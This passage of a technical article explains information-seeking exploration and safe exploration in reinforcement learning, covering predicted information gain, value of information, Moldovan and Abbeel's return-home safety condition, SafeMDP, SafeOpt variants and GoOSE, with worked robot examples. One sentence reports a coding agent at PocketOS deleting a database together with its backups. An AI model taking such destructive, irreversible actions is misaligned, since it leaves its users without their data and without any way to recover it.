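A reward for learning can also fail because of how the agent learns. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 such rewards in a test where an agent chose which of several quantities to observe. Some quantities were stable, some drifted, and some were too noisy to learn. Each quantity had its own estimator, which moved its estimate a fraction of the way towards every new reading. Suppose an estimator is tracking a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1. If the fraction is fixed at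 a tenth, the estimate moves by about 0.05 on every toss forever, and the agent counts these movements as learning. If the fraction shrinks as one over the number of tosses, the movement falls to 0.005 by the hundredth toss. Linke and colleagues found that simple rewards for the amount of learning worked well as long as each estimator made smaller updates when it could make no more progress and larger ones when it could.

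### Information that lies several steps away

A one-step calculation of expected gain assigns no value to an action that only makes later observations possible. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that takes 1 unit of the robot's battery to switch on and makes all later scans correct. Switching it on reveals nothing about the dock, so its expected gain is zero and the robot never chooses it. But switching on the lamp and scanning once yields 1 bit for 2 units of battery, compared with 0.74 bits for two scans in the dark.

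Little and Sommer's experiments show how much this matters when an agent has to travel to what it wants to learn. They scored an agent's model by its missing information, which is the KL divergence between the true distribution of next states and the agent's estimate, summed over all states and actions. For each action, the agent calculated how much it could expect this score to fall:

PIG(a, s) = Σ P̂(s*) · D(P̂ after seeing s* ‖ P̂)

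PIG stands for predicted information gain, P̂ is the agent's estimate for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s*. The formula resembles the third form above, but it compares predictions about the next state rather than beliefs about θ. It measures how much one observation should improve the agent's prediction of the next one. In the paper's simplest world, where the agent estimates ten probabilities for each action by counting, PIG is 0.044 bits for an action the agent has never tried and 0.012 bits after ten tries that all led to the same state.

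Little and Sommer tested agents in three kinds of world, with 200 examples of each. One kind was the 36-room mazes, and the other two had ten states each. In Dense Worlds, the simplest kind, any action can lead to any state. In 1-2-3 Worlds, the first action always leads to the same state, the second to one of two states and the third to one of three.

The comparison included an agent that could jump to any state before each action, which no robot can do. An ordinary agent that always took the action with the highest immediate gain did almost as well in Dense Worlds. It did much worse in the mazes, where its missing information, added up over the whole run, was on average about 3.6 times that of the jumping agent. In 1-2-3 Worlds the ratio was about 2.3.

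In the mazes, choosing the action with the highest immediate gain was no better than choosing at random. The agent could correctly calculate the immediate gain from each of its four possible moves, but this calculation didn't account for unexplored rooms on the other side of the maze. Random choice also did just as well in Dense Worlds, where it was already close to the best possible performance. One-step gain beat random choice only in 1-2-3 Worlds.

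The remedy was to plan. The agent worked backwards from ten steps ahead, adding to each action's own gain the gains it could expect to reach afterwards:

Q(a, s) = PIG(a, s) + 0.95 · Σ P̂(s′) · max Q(a′, s′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action the agent would take there. This procedure is called value iteration. Planning produced the largest improvement in the mazes and a moderate one in 1-2-3 Worlds. Although the agent planned with its own incomplete map, a version that planned with the true map was only slightly better, and only in the mazes.

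Simpler rules based on counting past actions or visits did not do as well. The edge-counting rule, which always takes the least-used action in the current state, was no better than random in any of the worlds. Heading for the least-visited states helped in the mazes, though far less than planning, and was worse than random in the other two worlds. Counts don't reflect that some actions take longer to learn than others. In a 1-2-3 World, one try of the first action reveals everything about it, while the third needs several tries.

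Rewarding the agent for past gains and training it with Q-learning, an approach similar in spirit to VIME's, also generally did worse than acting at random. Another comparison, in Little and Sommer's earlier preprint, shows that the weakness was mostly in Q-learning, which has to discover by repetition what a planner can work out from the map. When the agent planned ahead, past gains guided it as well as predicted ones in the mazes, though not in 1-2-3 Worlds. When it used Q-learning with predicted gains, it was still slow. These worlds are tiny, however, and this kind of planning takes much more computation as the number of states grows.

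Planning introduces another inaccuracy because the formula counts the same gain again on a second visit, even though an agent cannot learn the same thing twice. Discounting later gains by 5% per step only roughly compensates for this.

### Learning things that do not matter

Suppose each of the eight rooms in the dock robot's building has a nameplate in one of four colours, all equally likely, and the robot can read all the plates from the corridor using 1 unit of battery. If θ includes the colours, reading them yields 16 bits, thirty times as much as a scan. The robot would therefore read the plates first, even though this wouldn't help it find its dock.

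Decision theory measures usefulness by the value of information. If U(d, θ) is how good decision d turns out to be when the truth is θ, then

VOI(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · max_d E[U(d, θ) | o] − max_d E[U(d, θ)]

The value of an observation is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. If the robot had to choose a room immediately, it would be right 12.5% of the time. After one scan it would be right 22.5% of the time, and after one probe 25%. The plates would leave its chances at 12.5%, so their value is zero.

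Even information about the right subject may not change a decision. If the robot already gave room 1 a probability of 95% and room 8 the remaining 5%, a scan would have an expected gain of 0.115 bits. But room 1 would remain the better choice even if the scan pointed to the other half of the building, so no single scan could change the robot's decision. Two scans that both pointed there would change it, but one-step value of information misses this because, like one-step information gain, it covers only the next action.

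Calculating the value of information also requires a known task and a number for how good or bad each outcome is. A compromise is to measure information gain only about chosen targets. The designer replaces θ in the formula with the part of it that matters, such as the dock's location, and the plates then score zero. MacKay's paper distinguished three possible targets for a learning program, each leading to a different choice of data: all of its parameters, its predictions in a region of interest, and which of several models is correct.

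Schwartenbeck and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning about the present situation, such as checking whether there is milk in the fridge, and learning how the environment works, such as finding out what tea with milk tastes like. A robot that knows its building but has lost track of its location needs only the first kind.

An agent that doesn't know its future tasks has good reason to learn broadly. Little and Sommer interrupted their agents at various points and gave them problems they had not explored for, such as finding the quickest route between two states or collecting as much reward as possible in 100 steps. The planner that maximised information was the only strategy in the top group for both kinds of problem in all three kinds of world. It did better than BOSS, an established reinforcement-learning method, even at navigation, which BOSS had practised while exploring.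 But the planner could learn everything about a world of 10 or 36 states. An agent in a real building cannot, so it needs some way to leave out details it has no use for, such as nameplates.

Designers often simply add an information bonus to the task reward, as in VIME. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) examines what objective would produce such a bonus by itself. It represents an agent's goals as a distribution over the observations the agent would like to have. An agent that only tries to make desirable observations as likely as possible is an ordinary reward maximiser, and its objective contains no information bonus. If the agent instead tries to match its whole distribution of future observations to the desired one, its objective splits into a term for getting what it wants and a term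 that rewards information gain about hidden variables.

When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10% of the time, such an agent keeps choosing the worse one about a tenth of the time, as people often do in experiments. Millidge and colleagues accept that this loses reward in simple, unchanging tasks but suggest that the extra exploration may make up for it in complex or changing ones. Their derivation shows how an exploration bonus could arise, but the information it rewards need not be useful for the task, and a designer still has to decide how much weight to give the bonus relative to reward.

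### When the model itself is wrong

MacKay warned that all his measures assume the correct answer is among the program's hypotheses, and he thought this might be their main weakness. Suppose the dock robot's scanner is damaged and is now right only 60% of the time, but every hypothesis in the robot's belief assumes 90%. The robot still calculates an expected gain of 0.531 bits from a scan, although the expected gain at 60% accuracy is 0.029 bits.

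Besides wasting its battery, the robot would trust each result too much, which is worse. After one scan it would be 90% sure which half of the building the dock was in, but it would be wrong 40% of the time. If a second scan agreed with the first, it would be almost 99% sure when it should be only 69% sure. Many more scans would probably lead it to the right half, because correct results still outnumber wrong ones, but it would have little reason to keep scanning once it was almost 99% sure.

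Little and Sommer found that predicted and actual gains matched closely in all three kinds of world, but their agents started with correct priors. Little and Sommer left exploration under false priors to future work. The dock robot's designer could add the scanner's accuracy to θ, so that the robot would learn it along with the dock's location. This would enlarge the belief and slow the calculation, and some other assumption could still be wrong.

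A less demanding precaution is to check the model's predictions against what happens. Two scans from a 90% scanner should agree 82% of the time, and two from a 60% scanner only 52%. The robot can check how often its scans agree without knowing where the dock is. If the rate doesn't match the model's prediction, the robot should stop trusting its estimates of information gain until it has a better model of the scanner.

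## Working out which actions are safe to explore with

A cautious agent works out which actions it may take before it compares their expected information gain, so it has to judge actions it has never tried.

### Being able to get home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the agent can get back. They compare the exploring agent to a novice pilot who hovers a model helicopter just off the ground, low enough to land safely if the motor stops.

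Suppose an agent explores by following a policy πₒ, and someone calls it back at an unpredictable time T, when it is in state S_T. The exploration policy is safe at level δ (delta) if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

E_θ E[ P(home | S_T, πᵣ, θ) ] ≥ δ

P(home | S_T, πᵣ, θ) is the probability that the agent gets home from S_T by following πᵣ if the environment is θ. The inner average is over the time of the recall and all random outcomes on the way out, and the outer average is over the agent's belief about θ.

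For the coding agent at PocketOS, "home" would be a working database, and the return policy would be to restore a backup. The agent's call to the cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups, which left the agent with no return policy of its own.

### Why simpler definitions fail

Labeling each state or action as safe or unsafe doesn't always work, because its safety can depend on the rest of the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. The number of visits matters too. If each crossing of a bridge has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, a plan with two round trips is safe at level 0.95, because 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, but a plan with three is not, because 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94.

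The definition also requires a single return policy, whose success is averaged over the agent's belief about which environment it is in. This is because a way home can exist in every environment the agent considers possible without the agent knowing which way to go. Suppose the agent knows that either the left or the right turn leads home, but thinks each is equally likely to be the correct one. If it can't turn back after a wrong turn, it gets home only half the time, whichever it picks.

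Finally, the designer might average all the possible environments into one model and test policies on that. In the grid world from the first section, one of the five possible heights of a square would block the explorer's way back. If the square is that high, an attempt to climb it leaves the explorer where it was. In the average model, each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 80%, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time, and an explorer that keeps trying is certain to get home. In the real environment, the height is fixed, so if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, and the chance of getting home is only 80%.

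### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof starts from one of these problems, 3SAT. The task is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition can be met in three ways. They turn the list into a journey home with one stage per condition and three places at each stage, one for each way to meet the condition. The agent can leave a place only if the condition is met in that way. Each choice of values for the variables corresponds to one environment, and the journey is possible in at least one environment exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion environments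 to consider.

Their practical method uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure about:

penalty(s, a) = Σ E[ max(0, P̄(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P̄ is the average of P over the agent's belief. If the agent knows what an action does, P equals P̄ and the penalty is zero. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the probability of getting home in the average model, minus the penalties along the way, is never higher than the true value of the formula above. Any policy that passes this test is therefore safe, though the test rejects some safe policies.

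In the grid world, the penalty for each attempted climb is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Under the average model, the expected number of attempts is 1.25, so the estimated chance of getting home is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the test estimates twice the true risk of failure. An explorer with a safety level of 0.7 would therefore refuse the move even though it is safe enough.

The program first finds the best return policy from every state. It then looks for the policy with the highest exploration bonus among those that pass the test. On a simulated stretch of Martian terrain with 5,000 squares, this took about six seconds per step at a safety level of 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without a safety condition. The cautious explorer also learned more, reducing the entropy of its map by 7,680, compared with 3,214 for the unrestricted explorer, which soon got stuck in a crater.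 At a safety level of 0.70, the reduction was 35,975. An explorer that applied the 0.98 limit to the average model without penalties did as badly as the unrestricted one. All these figures come from one piece of terrain, and a safety condition would help much less on ground without traps.

### The dock robot's end door

Suppose the dock robot's designer sets the safety level at 0.99 and counts the corridor as home. Scans and probes both meet that level. The end door fails, despite its 2.85 bits of expected information gain, because the robot would have at most a 95% chance of coming back. The robot may choose among one scan and eight probes.

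But the definition averages over everything the policy might do, so it can allow an action that is too risky on its own if the policy takes it rarely enough. A robot that went through the end door with a probability of 20% and otherwise scanned would have a 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99 chance of getting home, which is just enough. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the best policies under their condition were usually random mixtures of this kind. Their program takes the safest action in the mixture, which here would be the scan.

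The program also makes a new plan after every step, and the limit applies to each plan separately, so the permitted risks can add up. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that has a 1% chance of being destroyed each time it takes a shortcut through a crowd. The shortcut earns an average of about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route, but half of the robots that always took it would be destroyed after 69 trips. A designer therefore has to decide whether the safety level covers one step or the whole exploration.

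If the 5% is pure chance, nothing the robot learns will make the end door permissible. But if it reflects the robot's uncertainty about whether the floor behind the door is sound, a reading of "sound" from a sensor that is right 90% of the time would raise the robot's confidence from 95% to 99.4%, and the door would meet the limit. An agent can therefore enlarge its safe set by learning from actions it is already allowed to take.

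### Growing a safe set from measurements

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that systematically works out which actions are safe. Each state s has a safety value r(s), and the agent must stay in states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent knows where every action leads, but it doesn't know r and can only take noisy measurements of it from states it visits.

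SafeMDP labels individual states as safe, which Moldovan and Abbeel's example seemed to rule out. It can do this because it assumes that each action always has the same result and that r never changes, so a state is equally safe on every visit.

Suppose a robot is exploring a raised walkway divided into cells one metre apart, numbered from 0. The safety value is the margin by which the floor can carry the robot, and the threshold is zero. The seed set is cells 0 and 1, which the builders have checked. At first, the robot knows only that the margin in these two cells is at least zero.

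The robot represents what it knows about r as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how similar the values of nearby states are likely to be. For every cell, the process gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), from which the robot calculates a lower bound:

l(s) = μ(s) − c · σ(s)

A larger c makes the robot more cautious. The robot keeps the highest lower bound it has found for each cell, so a cell that has qualified as safe stays in the safe set.

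Let c be 2. Before measuring, the robot expects a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Its sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot measures a margin of 2.0 in cell 1. The new mean there is 2.0 × 4/(4 + 0.04) = 1.98 and the new standard deviation is 0.20, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 1.58.

To judge cells it has not visited, the robot needs a limit on how fast the margin can change. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant, L. A cell s meets the safety test if there is a cell s′ already in the safe set for which

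l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two cells. Let L be 1 per metre. Before the measurement, the guaranteed margin in cell 2 was 0 − 1 = −1, so the robot could not go there. Now it is 1.58 − 1 = 0.58, and cell 2 passes. Cell 3 is two metres from cell 1, and its guaranteed margin is −0.42, so it remains closed.

The robot can measure cell 2 next, and if the lower bound there reaches 1, cell 3 will also pass. But if the true margins are 1.9 in cell 1 and 0.9 in cell 2, cell 3 will never pass, however many times the robot measures the first three cells and however strong the floor in cell 3 is.

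### Getting there and back

SafeMDP lets the agent visit a state only if the state passes the safety test and is both reachable and returnable. A state is reachable if the agent can get to it from the current safe set in one action. It is returnable if the agent can then get back to that set through states that all pass the safety test.

Suppose the robot can drive down a ledge from cell 1 to cell 2 but can't climb back up. Cell 2 has a strong enough floor and the robot can reach it, but SafeMDP excludes it because the robot would be stuck there. If a ramp that passes the safety test leads from cell 2 back to cell 0, cell 2 qualifies.

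The program finds the returnable states by working backwards from the current safe set. It adds every state that passes the safety test and has an action leading into the set, then repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. In the paper's simulation, a rover that skipped this check soon got stuck.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) expands the safe set faster than SafeMDP does. If the lower bound in each cell of a chain is already enough to guarantee that the next cell is safe, SafeMDP still adds only one cell per round, so a chain of m cells takes m − 1 rounds. The 2019 algorithm repeats the expansion until nothing changes, which adds the whole chain within a single round. It also uses upper bounds to calculate a second set, which contains everything that might still turn out to be safe. The agent can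 stop investigating anything outside it.

SafeMDP comes with a proof that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters a state below the threshold during exploration. The agent also eventually finds every state it can certify step by step from the seed set, to within a chosen accuracy. It can never certify a sound stretch of walkway if the only way to reach it is across a rotten one.

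### What the proof assumes

The seed set has to be correct. If the floor in cell 1 had a margin of −1, the robot would be standing on it before it had measured anything. A measurement of −1 would then give bounds of about −1.39 and −0.59, which contradict the builders' assurance that the margin is at least zero. The program can treat this contradiction as an alarm, but the floor may already have given way. An agent with no seed set cannot start the procedure.

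SafeMDP also needs the correct transitions. If the ramp from cell 2 doesn't actually lead back to cell 0, the return check fails. Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows for uncertain transitions but does not guarantee how much the agent will explore. Turchetta and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Biyik and colleagues in which the agent has to learn the transitions, but each action must have a fixed result and the observations must be free of noise.

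The smoothness assumption is harder to check. If the margin on the walkway can fall by 2.5 per metre instead of 1, cell 2 may have a margin of −0.5 even though the calculation guaranteed 0.58. Smoothness is also hard to justify for software, where changing one character in a file path can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. A designer would need a measure of distance that puts such commands far apart.

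### How wide the bounds have to be

SafeMDP's proof makes a second assumption about smoothness, which affects the choice of c. It requires a limit N on a number called the RKHS norm, which measures how strongly a function varies by the standard of the chosen kernel. The proof then sets

c² = 2N² + 300 · Iₜ · ln³(t/q)

where q is the accepted probability of failure and Iₜ is the most information that t measurements could provide about r. On the walkway, with N = 1.5 and q = 1%, a single measurement gives a c of about 260 instead of 2. The robot would have to measure cell 1 more than half a million times before it could enter cell 2.

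Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore used a small constant in their experiments. They also built the safe set from the Gaussian process's bounds alone, without the Lipschitz constant, so the proof does not cover the behaviour they observed. Turchetta and colleagues did the same in 2019, explaining that the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate in practice.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how risky this shortcut is. They used SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends, which tunes a machine's settings and can jump to any setting in its safe set. They ran it 10,000 times on a function with a norm of 10, accepting a 1% chance of failure and always giving it a valid Lipschitz constant. The table shows how many runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

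| How SafeOpt set the width of its bounds | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant c = 2 | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, norm wrongly given as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Newer formula, correct norm of 10 | 0 |

These runs all used a single function. In a broader test with 100 functions, bounds with c = 2 failed to contain the true function in about 27% of data sets on average. The failure rate varied greatly between functions, so a designer who has used c = 2 successfully on one machine has little assurance that it will work on the next.

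The newer formula is much less demanding than the one in SafeMDP's proof. On the walkway, it gives a c of about 5.2 after one measurement. The lower bound in cell 1 is then 0.94, just too low to open cell 2, but a second measurement of 2.0 raises it to 1.24. The robot therefore needs only one extra measurement for a valid guarantee, provided that the designer knows the norm.

Guessing a high norm can make exploration too slow. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, ran SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. It tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1. When the assumed norm was 25, it stayed safe but explored too cautiously to find the best setting in the available time. Designers also have little basis for judging whether a guess is high. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its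 ramifications for control*, argue that ordinary engineering knowledge does not yield a limit on the norm. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of algorithms that depend on such a limit.

### Weaker assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt, called LoSBO, whose safety does not depend on the norm. It needs only a Lipschitz constant and a limit E on how far a measurement can be wrong. After measuring y in state s′, the agent adds every state s for which

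y − E − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

If the walkway robot's sensor is never wrong by more than 0.6, its measurement of 2.0 in cell 1 guarantees a margin of 2.0 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 in cell 2. If both limits are correct, the agent never enters an unsafe state, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. The Gaussian process affects only where the agent measures next, so errors in it can waste time but can't make the agent unsafe. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely can. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it won't in some unusual cases, though they found none in their experiments.

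The designer still has to supply the Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. The agent can't safely estimate it by experiment, because the experiments would also have to be safe. But an engineer can explain what the constant means for a floor or a motor, and argue about whether a value is plausible.

*PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from the agent's own measurements. Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, rank them by norm and take a value near the top. As measurements accumulate, the random functions come closer to the true one and the estimate becomes tighter. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. In simulations that included a lunar lander, PACSBO never violated the safety limits, while SafeOpt with too low a norm repeatedly crashed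 the lander. PACSBO also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

Their proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the true function. If a machine's behaviour changes abruptly in a region the agent has not yet measured, its true function could have a much larger norm than any of the 1,000 random functions.

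## Choosing the most informative safe action

The dock robot can choose the safe action with the highest expected information gain per unit of battery, which favours a scan. This works because what the robot learns about the dock doesn't change which actions it may take.

On the raised walkway, each measurement also affects where the robot may go next. A measurement that reveals little about the robot's task can still be worth making, because it may allow the robot to enter the part of the walkway where it can do the task.

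Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested a program that searched for a machine's highest-scoring setting and could try only settings it had classified as safe. At each step it tried the safe setting that would reveal most about the highest score, with no separate aim of enlarging the safe set. The test used 50 random problems with 100 measurements each. When the score and the safety margin were the same function, the program did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the safe set was often a promising place to look for a high score. When the two were independent, it did very poorly. Its rule then gave little reason to measure at the edge, so it did little to enlarge the safe set.

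### Measuring where the safe set could grow

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, explores only at points where a measurement might enlarge the safe set. SafeMDP adapts the idea for an agent that has to travel between measurements. Besides the lower bound l(s) on each state's safety value, it uses an upper bound, u(s) = μ(s) + c · σ(s), and keeps the lowest one it has found. It repeats these steps:

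1. Update the bounds and work out the safe set, as in the previous section.
2. For each state s in the safe set, suppose that its safety value is as high as u(s). Keep s as a candidate if this would certify at least one state s′ that is still closed, which means that u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. Choose the candidate with the widest interval between its bounds.
4. Go there by the shortest path through the safe set and take a measurement.
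5. Stop when there are no candidates left, or when all their intervals are at most ε wide, where ε is the accuracy the designer wants.

Suppose the walkway robot has certified cells 0 to 8, and cell 9 is still closed. As before, L is 1 per metre, the threshold h is zero, c is 2 and the sensor noise ν is 0.2. The table shows the three cells with the widest intervals. A measurement yields ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²) bits of information about the floor, where σ is a quarter of the interval's width.

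| Cell | Bounds on its margin | Expected information | Best case for cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 1.43 bits | 4.5 − 7 = −2.5 |
| 7 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.59 bits | 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 0.77 bits | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 |

A robot that only maximised information would go back to cell 2. SafeMDP discards that cell because it is seven metres from cell 9, too far for even the best result there to guarantee anything about cell 9. It picks cell 8, the more uncertain of the other two.

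The robot makes this choice without considering distance. If the most uncertain candidates lie at opposite ends of a large safe set, it may spend most of its time driving between them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* notes that the rule gets the most from each measurement but leads to long paths.

The paper also proves a limit on the number of measurements. The robot will have certified everything it can, to within ε, by the first t for which

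t / (c² · Iₜ) ≥ 8n / (ε² · ln(1 + 1/ν²))

Here n is the number of states that the agent could safely reach, and Iₜ is again the most information that t measurements could provide. Halving ε raises the limit at least fourfold, and dividing the same floor into ten times as many cells raises it at least tenfold.

### The Mars test

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move in four directions. The real rover it was modelled on can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees as a precaution. The simulated rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill in one corner that it couldn't climb and a crater in another that it couldn't leave.

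On this terrain, safety depends on the move, because the rover can drive down slopes it can't climb. The program therefore treats each move as an extra state between two squares, and the difference in height sets that state's safety value. SafeMDP then works without other changes.

Each of the five explorers ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe move.

| Explorer | Result |
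|---|---|
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Most uncertain move anywhere, ignoring the slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Safe moves, ignoring the way back | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Most uncertain safe move with a way back, ignoring expansion | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the safe area |
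| SafeMDP | Stayed safe and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |

The explorers in the last two rows obeyed the same safety conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the selection rule. The fourth explorer often measured places like cell 2, where it was uncertain but could not gain any new ground. The other rows show that neither the slope limit nor the return check is enough on its own. However, this test, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, used a single piece of terrain with a crater in it.

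### Measuring what reveals most about safety elsewhere

SafeMDP's test for candidates considers only whether the best possible result would open a closed cell. It takes no account of how likely that result is or how noisy the sensor would be. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, calculate how much a measurement y at a safe point x would reveal about whether some other point z is safe:

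I(x; z) = H(z) − E[H(z | y)]

H(z) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the margin at z is above the threshold, so the formula gives the expected information gain for a single chosen target. The gain is largest when the agent is unsure of the answer and a measurement at x would probably settle it.

The exact average over all possible measurements has no convenient formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy. With the threshold at zero, and in bits,

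H(z) ≈ exp(−0.46 · (μ(z)/σ(z))²)

If the mean is one standard deviation above the threshold, the exact entropy is 0.631 bits and the approximation gives 0.632. The expected entropy after the measurement is then

E[H(z | y)] ≈ √[(1 − k²)/(1 − 0.08k²)] · exp(−0.46 · (μ(z)/σ(z))² / (1 − 0.08k²))

where k is the correlation between the measurement at x and the true margin at z. The Gaussian process supplies it: k = ρ · σ(x)/√(σ(x)² + ν²), where ρ is the correlation between the true margins at the two points. If k is zero, the entropy stays the same and the gain is zero.

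The algorithm has three steps, which it repeats:

1. Work out the safe set from the bounds of the Gaussian process.
2. Find the pair of points x and z with the highest I(x; z), where x must be in the safe set and z can be anywhere.
3. Measure at x and update the Gaussian process.

Suppose the walkway robot assigns equal probability to cell 9 being safe or unsafe, so H is 1 bit. Let ρ be 0.8 between cells 8 and 9, 0.5 between cells 7 and 9, and almost zero between cells 2 and 9. A measurement in cell 8 gives 0.22 bits of information about whether cell 9 is safe, one in cell 7 gives 0.07 bits, and one in cell 2 gives almost none. The robot picks cell 8, as SafeMDP would.

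The two rules choose different cells if the sensor works badly in cell 8, perhaps because the floor there vibrates. If the noise there rises to 1.0, a measurement gives only 0.02 bits, so the information rule switches to cell 7. SafeMDP continues to pick cell 8 until cell 8's interval is narrower than cell 7's. That would take about seven measurements, even ignoring what they reveal about cell 7.

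#### Why the choice needs no Lipschitz constant

SafeMDP uses the Lipschitz constant L to determine which closed cells a measurement could open. The information rule doesn't need L for this, because the correlation ρ measures how much the margin in one place reveals about the margin in another. The designer still has to choose a kernel and a value of c that make the safety bounds valid.

Leaving out L matters because a wrong value can make the robot choose a poor measurement or stop too early, even when something else guarantees safety. Suppose the robot uses its Gaussian process to certify cells and L only to find candidates. If the designer sets L to 0.3, the best case for cell 9 from cell 2 becomes 4.5 − 2.1 = 2.4. Cell 2 is then a candidate, and the robot goes back to measure it because it has the widest interval. If L is 2, the best case for cell 9 from cell 8 is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4. No cell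 qualifies, so the robot stops although cell 9 might still be safe.

Bottero and colleagues produced both failures with the function e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is well above zero on the left and approaches 0.05 on the right. They compared their rule with StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that finishes expanding the safe set before it looks for the best setting. StageOpt wasted measurements on the left, where everything was obviously safe, when the constant was too low, and ran out of candidates on the right when it was too high.

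In a broader test on 100 random functions of two variables, with 100 measurements each, the area that the information rule classified as safe was at least as large as StageOpt's with any of the Lipschitz constants tested. But the information rule was about as efficient as a simpler rule, which uses the Gaussian process to check whether a measurement at the upper bound would enlarge the safe set and also needs no Lipschitz constant. The advantage over StageOpt may therefore come mostly from not needing the constant, rather than from the information formula.

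The formula's advantage was clearer when noise varied across the space. In tests with nine and ten adjustable parameters, averaged over 70 runs, it found better safe settings than the other two rules did with the same number of measurements. Those rules are based only on uncertainty, so they kept selecting measurements in the noisy half of the space and stayed closer to their starting point.

The 2022 paper proves that if the safe set stops growing, the remaining uncertainty inside it eventually shrinks to any level the designer chooses. The 2024 paper goes further for a finite number of settings, proving that with high probability the rule eventually certifies every setting that could be certified from the seed set at the chosen accuracy. The main practical difficulty is the search over pairs of points, which doubles the number of variables. When there are many variables, Bottero and colleagues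 search along one randomly chosen line at a time.

For programs that also have a task, Bottero and colleagues calculate two information gains for every safe setting, one about the safety of other settings and one about the highest score. The program takes the measurement with the largest gain of either kind. On the 50 random problems from the start of this section, this method did about as well as SafeOpt, whether or not the score and the safety margin were independent. It works best when the two have similar scales.

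### Learning only what the task needs

SafeMDP and the basic information rule both certify as much as they can, regardless of the agent's goal. If the walkway robot only has to fetch a tool from cell 5, certifying cell 9 doesn't help it. Turchetta and colleagues designed their 2019 algorithm, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), to avoid this waste. It works with any existing planner, including one that doesn't account for safety.

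GoOSE uses its two sets, the certified states and those that might still turn out to be safe, in these steps:

1. Let the planner propose a target from the states that might be safe.
2. If GoOSE has already certified the target, let the agent go there.
3. Otherwise, rank the uncertified states by how useful they would be for reaching the target. One option is to rank them by the cost of the cheapest route from each state to the target through states that might be safe.
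4. Take the highest-ranked state that a measurement could open. Among the certified states from which this is possible, measure the one with the widest interval, ignoring any whose interval is already narrower than ε.
5. Update both sets. If the target can no longer turn out to be safe, ask the planner for another one. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If the tool is in cell 5, the robot fetches it without further measurements. If the tool is in cell 12, GoOSE works through cells 9, 10 and 11, much as SafeMDP would. If the tool is on a side branch near cell 4, GoOSE measures around the entrance to the branch and leaves cell 9 closed.

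A poor ranking can slow exploration, but it doesn't lead the agent anywhere that SafeMDP would classify as unsafe. With any ranking, GoOSE has the same kind of limit on the number of measurements as SafeMDP, and if every state has the same rank, it chooses its measurements the same way.

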